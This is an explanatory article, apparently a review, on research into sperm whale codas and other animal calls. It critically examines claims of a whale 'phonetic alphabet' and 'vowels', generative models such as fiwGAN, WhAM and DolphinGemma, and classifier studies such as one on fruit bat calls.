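Successive codas from the same whale differed in duration by 0.05 seconds on average, compared with 0.08 seconds for random pairs of the same type. When a coda was longer than the one before it, the next was usually longer still, and the correlation between successive changes was 0.57. If durations varied at random around a fixed average, the correlation would be about −0.5 rather than zero, because a shorter coda would usually follow an unusually long one.

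Codas from two whales were also closer in duration when they overlapped. They differed by 0.099 seconds on average, compared with 0.129 seconds for non-overlapping codas of the same type. Sharma and colleagues conclude that whales hear and imitate each other's timing. Imitation is a natural explanation, but two whales might also speed up together because something has excited both.

An ornament is an extra click at the end of a coda. The researchers counted a final click as an ornament if the coda had one click more than its nearest neighbour within ten seconds. About 4% of codas had an ornament. To test whether these were ordinary codas with more clicks, the researchers removed the extra click. The shortened codas resembled neighbouring codas more closely than the complete codas had resembled others of their assigned rhythm, which supports treating the last click as an addition.

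Ornamented codas were more common at the beginning and end of a whale's series than elsewhere in it. The odds that a second whale would join in, pause or stop were 1.56 times as high after an ornamented coda as after a plain one. The paper presents this as a sign that whales notice ornaments. But ornaments are common near the start and end of a series, when a second whale is likely to join or stop anyway. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare ornamented and plain codas from the same point in an exchange.

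### What the "phonetic alphabet" means

With 18 rhythms, five tempos, an optional ornament and three kinds of rubato (lengthening, shortening or steady), there are

$$18\times5\times2\times3=540$$

possible combinations. The whales frequently used at least 143 of them, nearly seven times the 21 types on the old list. In bits, a choice among 21 equally common codas carries at most 4.4, a choice among 143 carries 7.2 and a choice among 540 carries 9.1. This is the basis for the statement by Sharma and colleagues that codas could carry up to twice as much information as people had thought. The true figure must be lower because the whales use some codas, especially 1+1+3, far more than others.

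The same sound can also count as more than one of the 143 combinations, because rubato depends on the previous coda. A coda of 1.20 seconds counts as lengthening if it follows one of 1.15 seconds and as shortening if it follows one of 1.25 seconds. A whale would have to remember the previous coda to detect the difference. Whales may well do this, but the count shows only which combinations analysts can distinguish.

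Sharma and colleagues call their chart of combinations a "sperm whale phonetic alphabet". They compare it to the International Phonetic Alphabet, which classifies human speech sounds by features such as where the tongue touches the mouth. The name is reasonable because a few features can describe many codas, but it doesn't mean that codas spell words. Replacing the "b" in "bat" with a "p" produces a different word, whereas nobody has shown that changing a coda's tempo gives whales a different message. The researchers assigned no meanings to the combinations and did no playback experiments. They describe combinatorial structure as a prerequisite for a language-like system in which meaningless parts form meaningful wholes.

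### One peak or two

Beguš, Sprouse and colleagues (2025), in *Vowel- and Diphthong-Like Spectral Patterns in Sperm Whale Codas*, examined the sound of the clicks. Results from a neural network that had learned to imitate codas led them to look at frequency. Their approach comes from phonetics. When someone sings "ah" and then "ee" on the same note, the vocal folds vibrate at the same rate, but the mouth changes shape and strengthens different bands of frequencies, called formants. A sperm whale makes clicks with its phonic lips, a structure in its nose that vibrates as air passes through. Beguš and colleagues suggest that an air sac beside the phonic lips shapes the sound as the mouth does in people.

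To make the clicks easier to compare, the team extracted 15 milliseconds around each click and joined the pieces, which removed the gaps. In spectrograms, some codas then showed one strong band below 10 kHz, and others showed two. The team called the first type a-codas and the second i-codas. The single band of an a-coda averages 5,780 Hz, and the two bands of an i-coda average 3,757 and 6,579 Hz. The codas resemble the human vowels "ah" and "ee" only loosely. The two lowest formants are further apart in "ee" than in "ah", but human vowels differ from codas in the frequencies and number of their formants.

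Press reports on this work and the studies that followed it give various numbers of codas, partly because the researchers used different parts of the collection:

| Codas | Which ones |
|---|---|
| 8,719 | All the EC-1 codas that Sharma and colleagues used |
| 3,948 | Codas from tag recordings, in order and with the caller noted |
| 1,375 | Codas made by the whale wearing the tag |
| 1,214 | The same, without unidentified whales and three whales that had few codas and no i-codas |
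| 1,121 | The 724 a-codas and 397 i-codas used to average the frequencies |

One author labelled the codas by eye. Separately, a program labelled individual clicks by counting peaks between 1 and 10 kHz, ignoring peaks less than a quarter as high as the tallest. It labelled clicks with two or more peaks "i" and the rest "a". This rule would produce two types even if the second peak's height varied continuously, because a click with a second peak at 24% of the tallest would count as "a" and one at 26% as "i". A graph of the second peak's height could show whether the clicks form two groups.

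The agreement among clicks in the same coda is better evidence. In 1,077 of the 1,375 codas, or 78%, every click had the same label. A coda has about five clicks, and about 35% of the labelled codas are i-codas. If each click had a 35% chance of being "i" regardless of the others, the proportion of five-click codas with matching clicks would be only

$$0.65^5+0.35^5\approx0.12$$

Something therefore makes the clicks in a coda alike. It could be the whale's control of its air sac, or anything else that changes little during the second or two a coda lasts.

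Whales sometimes switch type from one coda to the next. The paper transcribes an exchange between a whale called Pinchy and another whale. Pinchy's first 22 codas are, in order, seven i-codas, five a-codas, seven i-codas, two a-codas and one i-coda. That is four switches, whereas a random order with the same proportions would average about nine. Whatever determines the type seems to persist for several codas, and it could be a deliberate pattern or a mood.

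The team also measured formants with standard speech software, and the results matched the hand labels on 79.5% to 100% of codas, depending on the whale. These figures probably overstate the method's accuracy, because the team tried many settings and chose the ones that best matched the hand labels for each whale, without testing them on separate codas.

In some codas the frequency rises or falls from click to click. Beguš and colleagues call these diphthongs, after vowels that glide, like the one in "cow". One whale, TBB, made a falling coda and then a rising one while diving, so increasing depth alone can't explain the direction of the change.

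### Five patterns in the use of the two types

*The phonology of sperm whale coda vowels* (Beguš, Dąbkowski and colleagues, 2026) reports five patterns in how the whales use a-codas and i-codas, each with a parallel in human speech. A poster by Beguš and colleagues gives some of the statistics.

The proportion of i-codas varies with timing type. The 1+1+3 codas divide about equally between "a" and "i", while i-codas are less common in several other types, including 5R1 and 5R2. The researchers compare this to languages in which certain vowels tend to go with certain tones. According to Kemeny (2026), in *We’re one step closer to understanding the sperm whale ‘alphabet’*, they argue that random by-products of clicking wouldn't show such patterns. But by-products need not be random, because if whales make some coda types mainly when they are deeper or more excited, any effect of depth or excitement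 on the sound will also vary with coda type.

The a-codas last longer than the i-codas. Scientific American's *Sperm whales may make their own vowel sounds, similar to human language* mistakenly reports the opposite. The i-codas also seem to come in a short and a long form, while the a-codas have only one typical length. Beguš and colleagues compare this to languages such as Latin, where vowel length can distinguish words.

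The evidence for two lengths of i-coda comes from 1+1+3 codas made by four whales, and it is clear in at least three of them. Labelling errors could also explain the pattern. If some a-codas have a spurious second peak, the analysis will count them as i-codas, and because a-codas are longer, they could look like a separate group of long i-codas. Checking whether the long i-codas have weaker second peaks than the short ones would help test this.

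Individual whales also differ in how long their codas typically last. The average 1+1+3 a-coda lasts about 1.11 seconds for a whale called Atwood and 1.28 seconds for Pinchy. Individuals in almost any species differ in how fast they do things, so the parallel with people's different talking speeds is little evidence that codas resemble language.

In the last pattern, the first click of a new coda is more likely to be of the wrong type when a whale changes from an a-coda to an i-coda or the reverse. Clicks at the edge of a coda often match the neighbouring coda instead of their own. This resembles coarticulation, in which one speech sound affects the next because the tongue and lips take time to move. Maël Leroux, who studies primates and was not involved in the work, told Kemeny that this was one of the most striking points.

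Coarticulation would suggest that something in the whale's head takes time to change, but a slow drift in the animal's position could produce a similar effect. In a 1+1+3 coda, the long gaps come after the first and second clicks, so a drift would most often cross the line between "a" and "i" in one of those gaps. It should therefore leave the first two clicks mismatched about as often as the first alone. If the first click alone is mismatched much more often, drift is a poor explanation.

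### Could the second peak be an artefact?

Luke Rendell, a marine biologist at the University of St Andrews who has studied sperm whales for more than 30 years, called the comparison with vowels "completely nonsense" in Science News' *AI eavesdropped on whale chatter. It may have helped find something new*. He objected that there is no evidence that whales respond to the pattern. He also thinks the researchers did too little to rule out recording artefacts, because the pulses that make up a sperm whale click can create ripples in a recording that resemble the reported pattern.

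Such ripples come from interference. When a sound arrives together with a copy of itself delayed by a time *τ*, the two reinforce each other at some frequencies and cancel at others. If the copy has a strength *g* relative to the original, the power at frequency *f* is multiplied by

$$1+g^2+2g\cos(2\pi f\tau)$$

This gives peaks spaced 1/*τ* apart. In the Dominica recordings, the first and second pulses of a click were 3.1 milliseconds apart on average, which would put these peaks about 320 Hz apart, whereas the two peaks in an i-coda are about 2,800 Hz apart. The automatic peak count used only 3.5 milliseconds of each click, ending 1.5 milliseconds after its highest point, so it normally excluded the second pulse. The main series of pulses therefore probably doesn't explain the automatic counts. It is more likely to have affected the hand labels, which used 15 milliseconds of sound and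 so could include several pulses.

A faster echo remains possible. Peaks 2,800 Hz apart would require a delay of about 0.35 milliseconds, in which sound travels roughly half a metre through water. A reflection inside the whale's head could arrive that soon, and so could one from the sea surface, but only if the whale were very near it.

In an independent reanalysis of the public data, one researcher argues for an echo of this kind. The researcher set out to show that the pattern depended on the chosen settings, but over half of the alternative settings left at least 90% of the peak counts unchanged. The researcher accepted that the peaks were real and proposed that they come from interference between sound that leaves the head directly and sound that first bounces off the air sac.

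Part of the argument is that no known animal muscle could reshape the sound within a click lasting a few milliseconds. That is true, but a whale could set the shape of its air sac before a coda and hold it there. Whales typically begin a new coda about every four seconds, which leaves plenty of time to reshape the sac. Changes within a coda need faster control, but the clicks are usually at least a tenth of a second apart.

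According to the reanalysis, the upper peak of an i-coda is close to the single peak of an a-coda, as if an i-coda were an a-coda with a lower peak added. The match is closer for some whales than for others. The two frequencies are 6,563 and 6,266 Hz for Atwood, but 7,290 and 5,464 Hz for TBB.

The researchers' own physical model has trouble with the numbers too. They treat the air sac as a tube closed at both ends, with resonances at

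$$f_n=\frac{nc}{2L}$$

where *c* is the speed of sound in air, 343 metres per second, and *L* is the length of the tube. They show that one change in frequency within a diphthong would need the tube to lengthen by only about half a centimetre. The average a-coda also fits well. A tube of 3.0 cm has its first resonance at 5,780 Hz and its second above 10 kHz, outside the range of the peak count. For the lower peak of an i-coda, the tube would have to be 4.6 cm long. Its second resonance would then be at twice the frequency of the first, about 7,500 Hz, but the observed average is 6,579 Hz. A simple tube can't account for both peaks, though a real air sac has a more complicated shape.

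Even if the peaks come from an echo inside the head, the whale might be able to control that echo, and other whales might be able to hear it. The result would matter much less if the pattern depended mainly on where the microphone was. Toothed whales' clicks can sound different from the front, side and back. Beguš and colleagues used clicks from the tagged whale because the tag stays at a roughly constant distance from the source. Tags on two whales also recorded the same 17 codas at once, and these recordings matched almost fully. This is the most direct evidence against an artefact, but it comes from a single pair of whales.

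The whale's depth is a further concern. Its correlation with the peak's frequency was 0.59, so depth accounts statistically for about a third of the variation. The researchers expected some relationship because pressure shrinks the air sac as a whale dives. They reply that both coda types and the diphthongs occur at a range of depths, which shows that depth isn't the only cause. A model that predicted the coda type from depth, individual and position in the series would show how much variation is left for the whale to control.

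Beguš told Science News that he had always worried about an artefact and that the team had been very careful. He added that the same pattern appears in codas that other laboratories recorded with different equipment, but that work was unpublished when the article appeared.

### Arousal and the word "vowel"

Stephanie King, a marine biologist at the University of Bristol, accepts that the pattern might come from the whales but doubts that they notice it or produce it on purpose. She told Science News that the pattern might be related to arousal, meaning how alert or relaxed an animal is. Shane Gero, a co-author of the studies, agreed that it might reflect emotional state but wants to explore other possibilities.

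Arousal could explain Pinchy's runs of the same coda type, but it fits the overlapping codas less well. The published exchange has 17 pairs of codas less than a second apart with clear labels for both whales, and the labels match in only ten. If something excited both whales at once, more of the labels should match, unless the whales reacted differently. One exchange is too little to decide between the explanations. Even if arousal does produce the pattern, other whales could still find it useful, since an animal can benefit from knowing that its companion is alarmed. But the comparison with vowels would be misleading, because a speaker can say any vowel calmly or in a panic.

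Denise Herzing, who has studied dolphins for over 40 years, objects to the word "vowels" because people may conclude that whales have something like human language. She believes unfounded claims about dolphins in the 1960s and 1970s held back research on their communication for a long time. She still thinks the pattern is "well worth exploring".

Beguš and colleagues call their terms an analogy and acknowledge that human vowels distinguish meanings, while coda vowels have no established function. They defend the name by arguing that the sounds and the way whales produce them resemble vowels. Beguš was less guarded in National Geographic's *Sperm whale speech has human-like 'vowels'*, calling the coda system "clean, razor-sharp, precise", although 22% of the codas in the paper contain at least one click of the other type. "One-peak" and "two-peak" codas would describe the same observations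 without suggesting an answer to the dispute.

### Recordings that could settle the dispute

The best test would record the same codas from several known positions, with a tag on the whale and hydrophones in front of, beside and behind it. If a coda has two peaks from every direction, the tag's position isn't creating them. If it has two peaks from one direction but only one peak from another, listeners in different places receive different "vowels", and whales would have difficulty using them. The recordings should cover many whales at different depths, and each recording should be labeled by someone who doesn't know what the other microphones recorded.

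Publishing codas recorded by other laboratories would also help, especially if researchers fixed the labelling rule before looking at the recordings. Recordings of other clans could show whether the proportions of a-codas and i-codas vary with dialect. If whales learn when to use a-codas and i-codas, as they appear to learn their coda types, clans should differ in these proportions even in similar situations. Such differences would be hard to explain by echoes alone.

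### A birth and passing ships

Two studies from 2026 connect changes in codas with events around the whales. *Description of a collaborative sperm whale birth* (Aluma, Baron and colleagues, 2026) covers a birth that all 11 members of one social unit attended. The birth lasted 34 minutes after the calf's tail flukes emerged. The whales' coda style changed significantly at key moments, including the start of the birth and an encounter with short-finned pilot whales soon afterwards. Harvard SEAS's *Studies documenting rare sperm whale birth and ancient cooperative care released* says that the sounds included vowel-like structures.

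The timing makes it plausible that the changes were related to these events. But a birth alters many things at once, including how excited the whales are, how close together they swim and which of them are calling. Gero told Inside Climate News, in *Inside a Rare Sperm Whale Birth Reshaping How Scientists Understand Animal Cooperation*, that linking calls to individual whales is still slow and painstaking. Without those links, a change in the group's style could mean that each whale called differently or only that different whales were calling. Connecting any style of coda with birth itself would require recordings of more births, and of other exciting events for comparison.

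Diamant and colleagues studied how ship noise affects codas, using nearly 1,400 codas from tags on 15 whales off Dominica. Kemeny (2026), in *When ships are nearby, sperm whales change their calls*, reports that when ships were present, the whales made shorter codas, a larger proportion of a-codas, and more codas with mismatched clicks. Smithsonian Magazine's *Sperm whales seem to change their calls when ships are near* dates the recordings to between 2014 and 2016, so they probably overlap heavily with those in the earlier vowel studies and shouldn't count as independent confirmation of the two coda types.

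Beguš suggested to Kemeny that a change in vowels near ships might be "the first glimpse of meaning". But David Gruber, the founder of Project CETI and another co-author, said nobody knew whether the whales were communicating about the boats or adjusting to the noise. The researchers think the mismatched clicks may be due to noise distorting the recordings.

Noise could also have produced the increase in a-codas by hiding the weaker peak of some i-codas, making them look like a-codas even though the whales made the same sound as before. The shorter durations are harder to explain this way, because relabelling codas doesn't change the average length of the whole collection, and the timing of loud clicks is relatively easy to measure in noise. They may be a real response to ships, or the whales may have been doing something different when ships were near. Researchers could check the labels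 by adding recorded ship noise to codas from quiet periods and counting how many i-codas are then labelled as a-codas.

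## Models that generate animal calls

The dispute over whale "vowels" began with artificial codas. Before Beguš and his colleagues measured the frequencies of real codas, they trained a neural network to imitate codas, and frequency turned out to matter in the imitations. Researchers can change one input to such a network, keep the rest fixed and measure how the sound changes, which they can't do with a whale. It is harder to show that what they learn about the network also applies to the animal.

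### Hiding a code in a coda

*Approaching an unknown communication system by latent space exploration and causal inference* (Beguš, Leban and Gero, 2023) uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two networks train against each other. The generator turns numbers into short clips of sound, and the discriminator learns to tell these clips from real codas. Training adjusts the generator so that the discriminator makes more mistakes, so the clips gradually come to resemble the recordings.

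Their version, fiwGAN, adds a code and a third network. The generator takes in 100 numbers, of which 95 are random noise and five are the code. Each number in the code is a bit, either 0 or 1 during training, so there are 32 possible codes. The third network receives only the finished clip and has to work out which code went into it. The full training objective is

$$\min_{G,Q}\,\max_{D}\;\; V(D,G)-\lambda\,L(G,Q)$$

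where *V* measures how well the discriminator *D* separates real codas from the output of the generator *G*. *L* is a lower bound on the mutual information between the code and the clip, as the third network *Q* recovers it, and *λ* sets how much this counts.

Suppose the generator encoded one bit by adding a squeal. The third network would decode it easily, but the discriminator would reject the clip because real codas don't contain squeals. The generator does better by encoding the bit in a property that already varies among real codas, such as the number of clicks. The researchers hypothesize that whales may use the same properties to convey information.

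Researchers trained a network on 2,209 codas recorded by tags on whales off Dominica. The codas belonged to the five most common types, which all have four or five clicks.

### Turning up one bit at a time

At ordinary settings, each bit affected several properties of the sound at once. The researchers separated the effects by raising one bit to as much as 12.5, far outside its training range, while leaving the other four at zero. At such extreme values, a bit's main effect tends to be much stronger than its side effects.

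They repeated this with the same 2,500 sets of random noise at every setting, so each clip had counterparts that differed only in that bit. If *Y<sub>i</sub>*(*t*) is a property of clip *i*, such as its number of clicks, when the bit is set to *t*, the average effect compared with a starting value *t*<sub>0</sub> is

$$\hat{\tau}(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(Y_i(t)-Y_i(t_0)\bigr)$$

with *N* = 2,500. The researchers call the method causal disentanglement with extreme values. As they turned up each bit in turn, the effect on the number of clicks levelled off for four of the five, while the remaining one kept adding clicks. They concluded that this bit encodes the number of clicks, and they matched other bits to other properties in the same way:

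| Bit | Property of the coda | Did biologists already consider it important? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Number of clicks, their spacing and the regularity of their timing | Yes |
| 0 | Average frequency of the clicks | No |
| 3 | How much the frequency varies from click to click | No |
| 2 and 4 | No match among the properties tested | |

Bit 1 matches what biologists already knew, so it serves as a check that the method can find real patterns. Raising its value produced codas with more clicks, spaced more closely and evenly, as in real codas with many clicks. The network also produced codas of up to 11 clicks. Beguš and colleagues take this as a sign that it had inferred a rule that extends to codas absent from its training data.

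These results could have less impressive explanations. The training clips still contained some clicks from other whales, so a few of them probably had more than five clicks. A network of this kind also makes clips of a fixed length, which may have forced the extra clicks closer together. The output became noisier at extreme settings, and when the click-counting program found several possible sets of clicks, it chose the most evenly spaced set. This could have made the noisier codas look more regular than they were.

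The two new properties led to reports of one-peak and two-peak codas and of frequencies that glide. Above the training range, bit 0 affected average frequency more than eight times as much as any other bit did. Added hiss would also raise the average, because it extends to higher frequencies than most of a coda's energy. But noise also increased with other bits, and the frequency rose much less, so hiss is probably not the whole explanation.

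The researchers treat the later findings as support for the method, and those findings show that it pointed to a property that varies in real codas. But the follow-up used recordings from the same project, so any effect of the tags or the whales' depth on frequency could have influenced both studies.

### Features that matter to the network

The word "causal" in the method's name refers to cause and effect within the network. Because the researchers controlled every input, the experiment shows convincingly that changing bit 0 changes the frequency of the generated clicks. It provides no evidence about what causes a whale to change frequency or what happens when another whale hears the difference.

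Beguš and colleagues argue that because the code can represent only a few properties, the network must use ones that are critical to making convincing codas. That may be true, but a property can be critical to a convincing imitation without being part of the message. A network trained on old gramophone records might use one bit of its code for the amount of crackle, which varies between records and is easy to detect, even though no singer meant to communicate it.

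They also argue that the same architecture, trained on recordings of speech, has learned to associate bits with words and parts of words. This shows that it can find meaningful properties when they exist. To judge whether a new property it finds in whale codas is likely to be meaningful, we would also need to know how often it uses bits to encode meaningless properties of speech, such as the speaker's distance from the microphone.

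The method also depends on human assumptions, because someone has to think of each property and write a program to measure it. Bits 2 and 4 may encode properties that nobody tested. The network is most useful for suggesting what to measure in real codas. According to Science News, Gero's team is now collecting data on where the whales are and what they are doing when they make each kind of coda. These data could show whether any of the properties depends on context.

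### From music to codas

WhAM, the Whale Acoustics Model, can continue or vary a particular recording, which the GAN can't do because it generates codas from random numbers. Orr Paradise and colleagues at Project CETI and several universities presented the model in the paper *WhAM* at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2025.

They started from VampNet, a model trained on 797,000 music tracks. VampNet converts sound into tokens, which are entries from a fixed list of short sound patterns, and like HuBERT it learns by predicting hidden tokens. To produce new sound, it takes a recording as a prompt, hides part of it, fills the gaps over several passes, and turns the tokens back into audio.

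The team trained VampNet further in two stages, first on about 17 hours of animal sounds from general collections, then on 10,160 codas (about six hours of sound) from the Dominica Sperm Whale Project and Project CETI. Both stages together took five days on a single graphics processor. The team did not change the conversion between sound and tokens, so WhAM represents whale clicks with patterns learned from music. They warn that this may lose detail, including the frequencies in the disputed "vowels".

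WhAM turns almost any sound into something like a coda. *We Are One Step Closer to Understanding Whales. What Now?* describes Fishman snapping her fingers into Paradise's laptop and getting back a coda with a prediction of the clicks that might follow. The WhAM paper calls this "acoustic translation" and clearly distinguishes it from translating meaning. "Imitation" would be a safer word, since a finger snap has no message to translate.

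### Judging the imitations

The developers first compared natural and generated codas by computer, using Fréchet audio distance. A pretrained sound model, in this case BirdNET, turns every clip in two collections into an embedding, and the distance between the collections is

$$\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\operatorname{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

where *μ*<sub>1</sub> and *μ*<sub>2</sub> are the average embeddings and *Σ*<sub>1</sub> and *Σ*<sub>2</sub> describe how the embeddings spread around them. On a scale where the largest distance in the test was 1, two separate sets of natural codas were 0.21 apart. When the team fed WhAM the calls of 12 species of marine mammal, the output from four of them came closer to natural codas than that. So did the output from random digital beeps.

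Fishman reports that for four species WhAM's codas were indistinguishable from real ones, but this is true only by the distance measure. That measure compares the averages and spreads of whole collections, so two collections can match even if a listener could pick out every fake. The success of the beeps also suggests that the measure is easy to satisfy.

Human listeners were harder to fool. Five experts, with between 3 and 20 years' experience of working with codas, heard 30 pairs of clips. Each pair consisted of a natural coda and a version that WhAM had made from it, and the experts had to identify the artificial one. They were right 81% of the time, and 83% when they could also look at spectrograms. If an expert recognises a fake in some fraction *d* of pairs and guesses in the rest, her accuracy is

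$$d+\frac{1-d}{2}=\frac{1+d}{2}$$

so 81% corresponds to recognising the fake in about 62% of pairs. The developers emphasise that spectrograms helped very little, which suggests that the codas have no glaring visible flaws. Even so, the experts could usually tell.

In another test, the experts sorted 25 single clips into natural and artificial. They wrongly called 36% of the natural codas artificial. They correctly identified as artificial 75% of the clips that WhAM had made from walrus calls. The paper reports that one expert identified exactly half of these, which can't be quite right because there were only five.

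Most of the experts thought that WhAM had preserved the rhythm of codas. In the paired tests, some of that rhythm may have come directly from the natural coda used as a prompt, because WhAM's method can leave parts of the prompt unchanged. The experts also noticed clicks that started and stopped too abruptly, unnatural background noise, and timing that sounded more like echolocation, the clicking whales use to find prey. The comment about timing led the team to discover echolocation clicks among the supposed codas in the training data.

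In *Music of the Deep*, Sinha and Chavan (2026) used six pretrained sound models to compare 45 of WhAM's clips with natural codas of similar length. In five of the six, the generated codas were further from natural ones than two sets of natural codas were from each other. They then tried to match the clips more closely on noise, loudness peaks and frequency, but only 12 of the 45 fell within the natural range on every measure. Those 12 still differed from natural codas in all six models, though only one difference remained statistically significant after correction for six comparisons. The natural codas may have been recorded with different equipment, so it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from WhAM.

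### What WhAM learned about whales

If a model can imitate codas, its internal representation of them might be useful for classification. The developers trained small classifiers on WhAM's embeddings and compared the accuracy with that of AVES and BirdNET, which learned from animal sounds but don't generate any:

| Task | WhAM | AVES | BirdNET | Always giving the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
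| Detecting a coda | 91.3% | 92.8% | 93.0% | 60.9% |
| Rhythm | 87.4% | 90.4% | 88.6% | 60.9% |
| Social unit | 70.5% | 92.0% | 93.2% | 35.1% |
| "Vowel" type | 85.2% | 91.8% | 85.9% | 66.3% |

When WhAM and the original VampNet were given the same classification tests, WhAM's additional training on animal and whale sounds made no significant difference to the scores. This casts doubt on the conclusion in *WhAM* that useful acoustic features emerge from learning to generate codas. A model of music already contained nearly everything the classifiers needed, just as models of human speech did for many other animals. The whale training was essential for making the output sound like codas, but the classification scores are not evidence that WhAM learned how codas work.

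### DolphinGemma

Google's *DolphinGemma*, an announcement from April 2025, describes a model built with Georgia Tech and the Wild Dolphin Project, which has studied one community of Atlantic spotted dolphins in the Bahamas since 1985. A program called SoundStream turns the project's recordings into tokens. DolphinGemma then learns to predict each token from the ones before it, as a language model does with text. It assigns a sequence of tokens *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x<sub>n</sub>* the probability

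$$p(x_1,\ldots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}p(x_t\mid x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1})$$

The model generates sound by picking a likely next token, adding it to the sequence and repeating. It has about 400 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, so it is small enough to run on the phones that the researchers take into the field.

Google said that the Wild Dolphin Project was starting to use DolphinGemma that season to find recurring patterns in its recordings. The model could also assist CHAT, a separate underwater computer that plays invented whistles, each standing for an object such as a scarf or a piece of seagrass. The researchers hope that dolphins will copy a whistle to ask for the object. DolphinGemma might recognise a copy before the dolphin finishes it, which would let a diver respond faster. People chose what the CHAT whistles stand for, so success with CHAT would not reveal what any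 natural whistle means.

Thad Starner of Georgia Tech and Google DeepMind told Scientific American that about half of the early output was ocean background noise. This is a natural result of the training, which rewards predicting the whole recording, including the sound of waves.

Google and its partners do not appear to have published an evaluation of the model since then. In August 2026 Google DeepMind still described it as in training. Starner, Herzing and a colleague used a version of Whisper instead for their 2026 comparison of fighting and playing dolphins.

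### Fluent without anyone knowing the meaning

Suppose dolphins answer a certain whistle with a squawk if a shark is near and with a buzz if not. A shark is near half the time, but nothing in the recordings except the answer shows whether one is. A model that gives each answer a probability of one half would then generate sequences with the right statistics, and no model could do better on held-out recordings. But if it answered a real dolphin, it would give the wrong answer half the time.

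People would notice such errors in a language model's output because they can read the text and compare it with the world, but nobody can do this for dolphins. The tests of *GmSLM* (2025), a generative model of marmoset calls, included shuffled and reversed sequences and Fréchet audio distance, all of which measure resemblance to recordings.

To supply the missing context, Deng, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a model to produce calls from written descriptions of behaviour (*Behavior-Conditioned Animal Vocalization Generation*). They used 31,191 recordings of hyenas, meerkats, marmosets, goats, zebras and zebra finches, which biologists had sorted into 42 call types. A classifier trained on real calls recognised the intended type in 62% of the generated calls, compared with 89% of real ones. The figure fell to 23% when the model received only the name of the species, so it was using the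 descriptions.

Deng and colleagues summarised what biologists had written about each call type, and a language model turned each summary into hundreds of descriptions, which nobody checked by hand. The researchers then paired recordings at random with descriptions for the same type, so the descriptions were not observations of the animals in the recordings. If the biologists had misunderstood a call, the model would reproduce their mistake fluently. The researchers say their results show that the model responds to call types, not that it understands behaviour. Bats are not among the six species, but a generator of bat calls trained on people's labels would have the same limitation.

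### What experts can't judge

A listening test measures whether people who know the recordings can tell natural calls from generated ones, but whales might listen for different things. Some of WhAM's experts identified fakes by the background noise, which a whale could well ignore, and a whale might reject a coda because of a detail that all five experts missed. Even if the generated codas fooled every expert, the test would not establish that whales accept them.

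Only the animals' responses can show that, and generated calls could make playback experiments more precise. Two natural codas usually differ in several ways, but a good generator could produce two that differ only in frequency. If whales consistently responded differently to the two, that would show that frequency matters to them, but not what it means. *WhAM* acknowledges that its codas may not yet be good enough for playback.

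According to Fishman, Project CETI's scientists hope eventually to run many of these tests on WhAM first, because whales have reacted to playbacks by falling silent, swimming away and even charging boats. This could help them discard bad ideas without disturbing any whales. But WhAM learned only from recordings of codas, other animals and music. If it generates different sounds after two versions of a coda, that reflects what tended to surround similar sounds in those recordings, so whales may still treat the two versions alike.

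## Predicting who is calling, to whom and in what situation

Deng and colleagues paired their recordings with general descriptions of when each type of call occurs. Other researchers note, for each call, which animal made it, which animal it was addressing, and whether the animals were feeding, fighting or looking for each other. They then train a classifier to predict one of these facts from the sound alone, and test it on calls left out of training.

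Classifiers have predicted the caller, the addressee or the situation from the calls of bats, monkeys, whales and elephants, and the claim that elephants have names rests partly on one such classifier. But the scores are easy to misread because confounds can raise them.

### Scores and chance levels

A score means little until we know what guessing would achieve. With four equally common contexts, random guessing is right 25% of the time, but contexts are seldom equally common. If an animal gives 90 food calls and 10 alarm calls, a program that always answers "food" is right 90% of the time. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by scoring each class separately and averaging the results:

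$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\text{calls of class }k\text{ labelled correctly}}{\text{all calls of class }k}$$

where *K* is the number of classes. The program gets all the food calls right and none of the alarm calls, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

Researchers can also find the chance level with a permutation test, in which they repeatedly shuffle the labels among the calls, retrain the classifier and record its score.

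Wrong notes affect the score too. Suppose observers confuse two contexts at random in a fraction *e* of cases. A classifier whose true accuracy is *a* will appear to have an accuracy of

$$a(1-e)+(1-a)e$$

so even a perfect classifier scores only 80% if a fifth of the notes are wrong. Errors that follow the sound have the opposite effect. If an observer can't see the animals and assumes that every harsh call came from a fight, the classifier will learn the observer's rule and score well.

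### When a voice gives away the context

Suppose monkeys A and B gave 100 food calls and 100 alarm calls between them. A gave 90 of the food calls and 10 of the alarm calls, and B gave the rest. A program that can only tell their voices apart will label all of A's calls "food" and all of B's "alarm", and be right for 180 of the 200 calls, or 90%. Balanced accuracy won't show that the program is only recognizing voices, because it gets 90 calls of each kind right. A permutation test won't show it either, since shuffled labels would give about 50% and the result would look highly significant.

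Two checks expose the problem. The program will be right about half the time on new monkeys that give equal numbers of food and alarm calls, because their voices don't indicate the context. When tested only on A's calls, it will always predict "food", which gives a balanced accuracy of 50%.

A classifier can pass the check on single callers and still fail on new ones. If every monkey had a different food call, the calls would carry information about food, but a program trained on some monkeys couldn't recognise the food calls of others.

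The voice also helps anyone who knows the two monkeys to guess the context, removing 0.53 bits of the 1 bit of uncertainty. But this does not show that the monkeys have different calls for food and danger.

### Fruit bats and their squabbles

In *Everyday bat vocalizations contain information about emitter, addressee, context, and behavior*, Prat, Taub and Yovel (2016) filmed and recorded 22 Egyptian fruit bats around the clock for 75 days. Trained students watched the videos and noted who called, to whom, in what situation and what happened next. They identified the caller by its mouth movements and left out any call they were unsure about. This was the main reason almost 90% of the 162,376 recorded calls were excluded. The final analysis used 14,863 calls from seven adult females.

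The calls came from quarrels, and earlier studies would probably have put them all in a single "aggressive" category. Prat and colleagues divided them into quarrels over food, over places in the sleeping cluster, between bats perched close together, and between females and males trying to mate with them. These calls sound similar to people. The program used a method that engineers had developed to recognise human speakers. It represented each 20-millisecond slice of a call as 64 numbers that summarise its frequencies, and compared the call with a statistical model of each class.

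| What the program had to identify | Balanced accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Caller, out of seven | 71% | 14% |
| Caller, out of 15 (with bats from an earlier experiment) | 56% | 7% |
| Context, out of four | 61% | 25% |
| Addressee of one female's calls, out of three | 50% | 33% |
| Sex of the addressee | 64% | 50% |
| Whether the bats then parted or stayed together | 62% | 50% |

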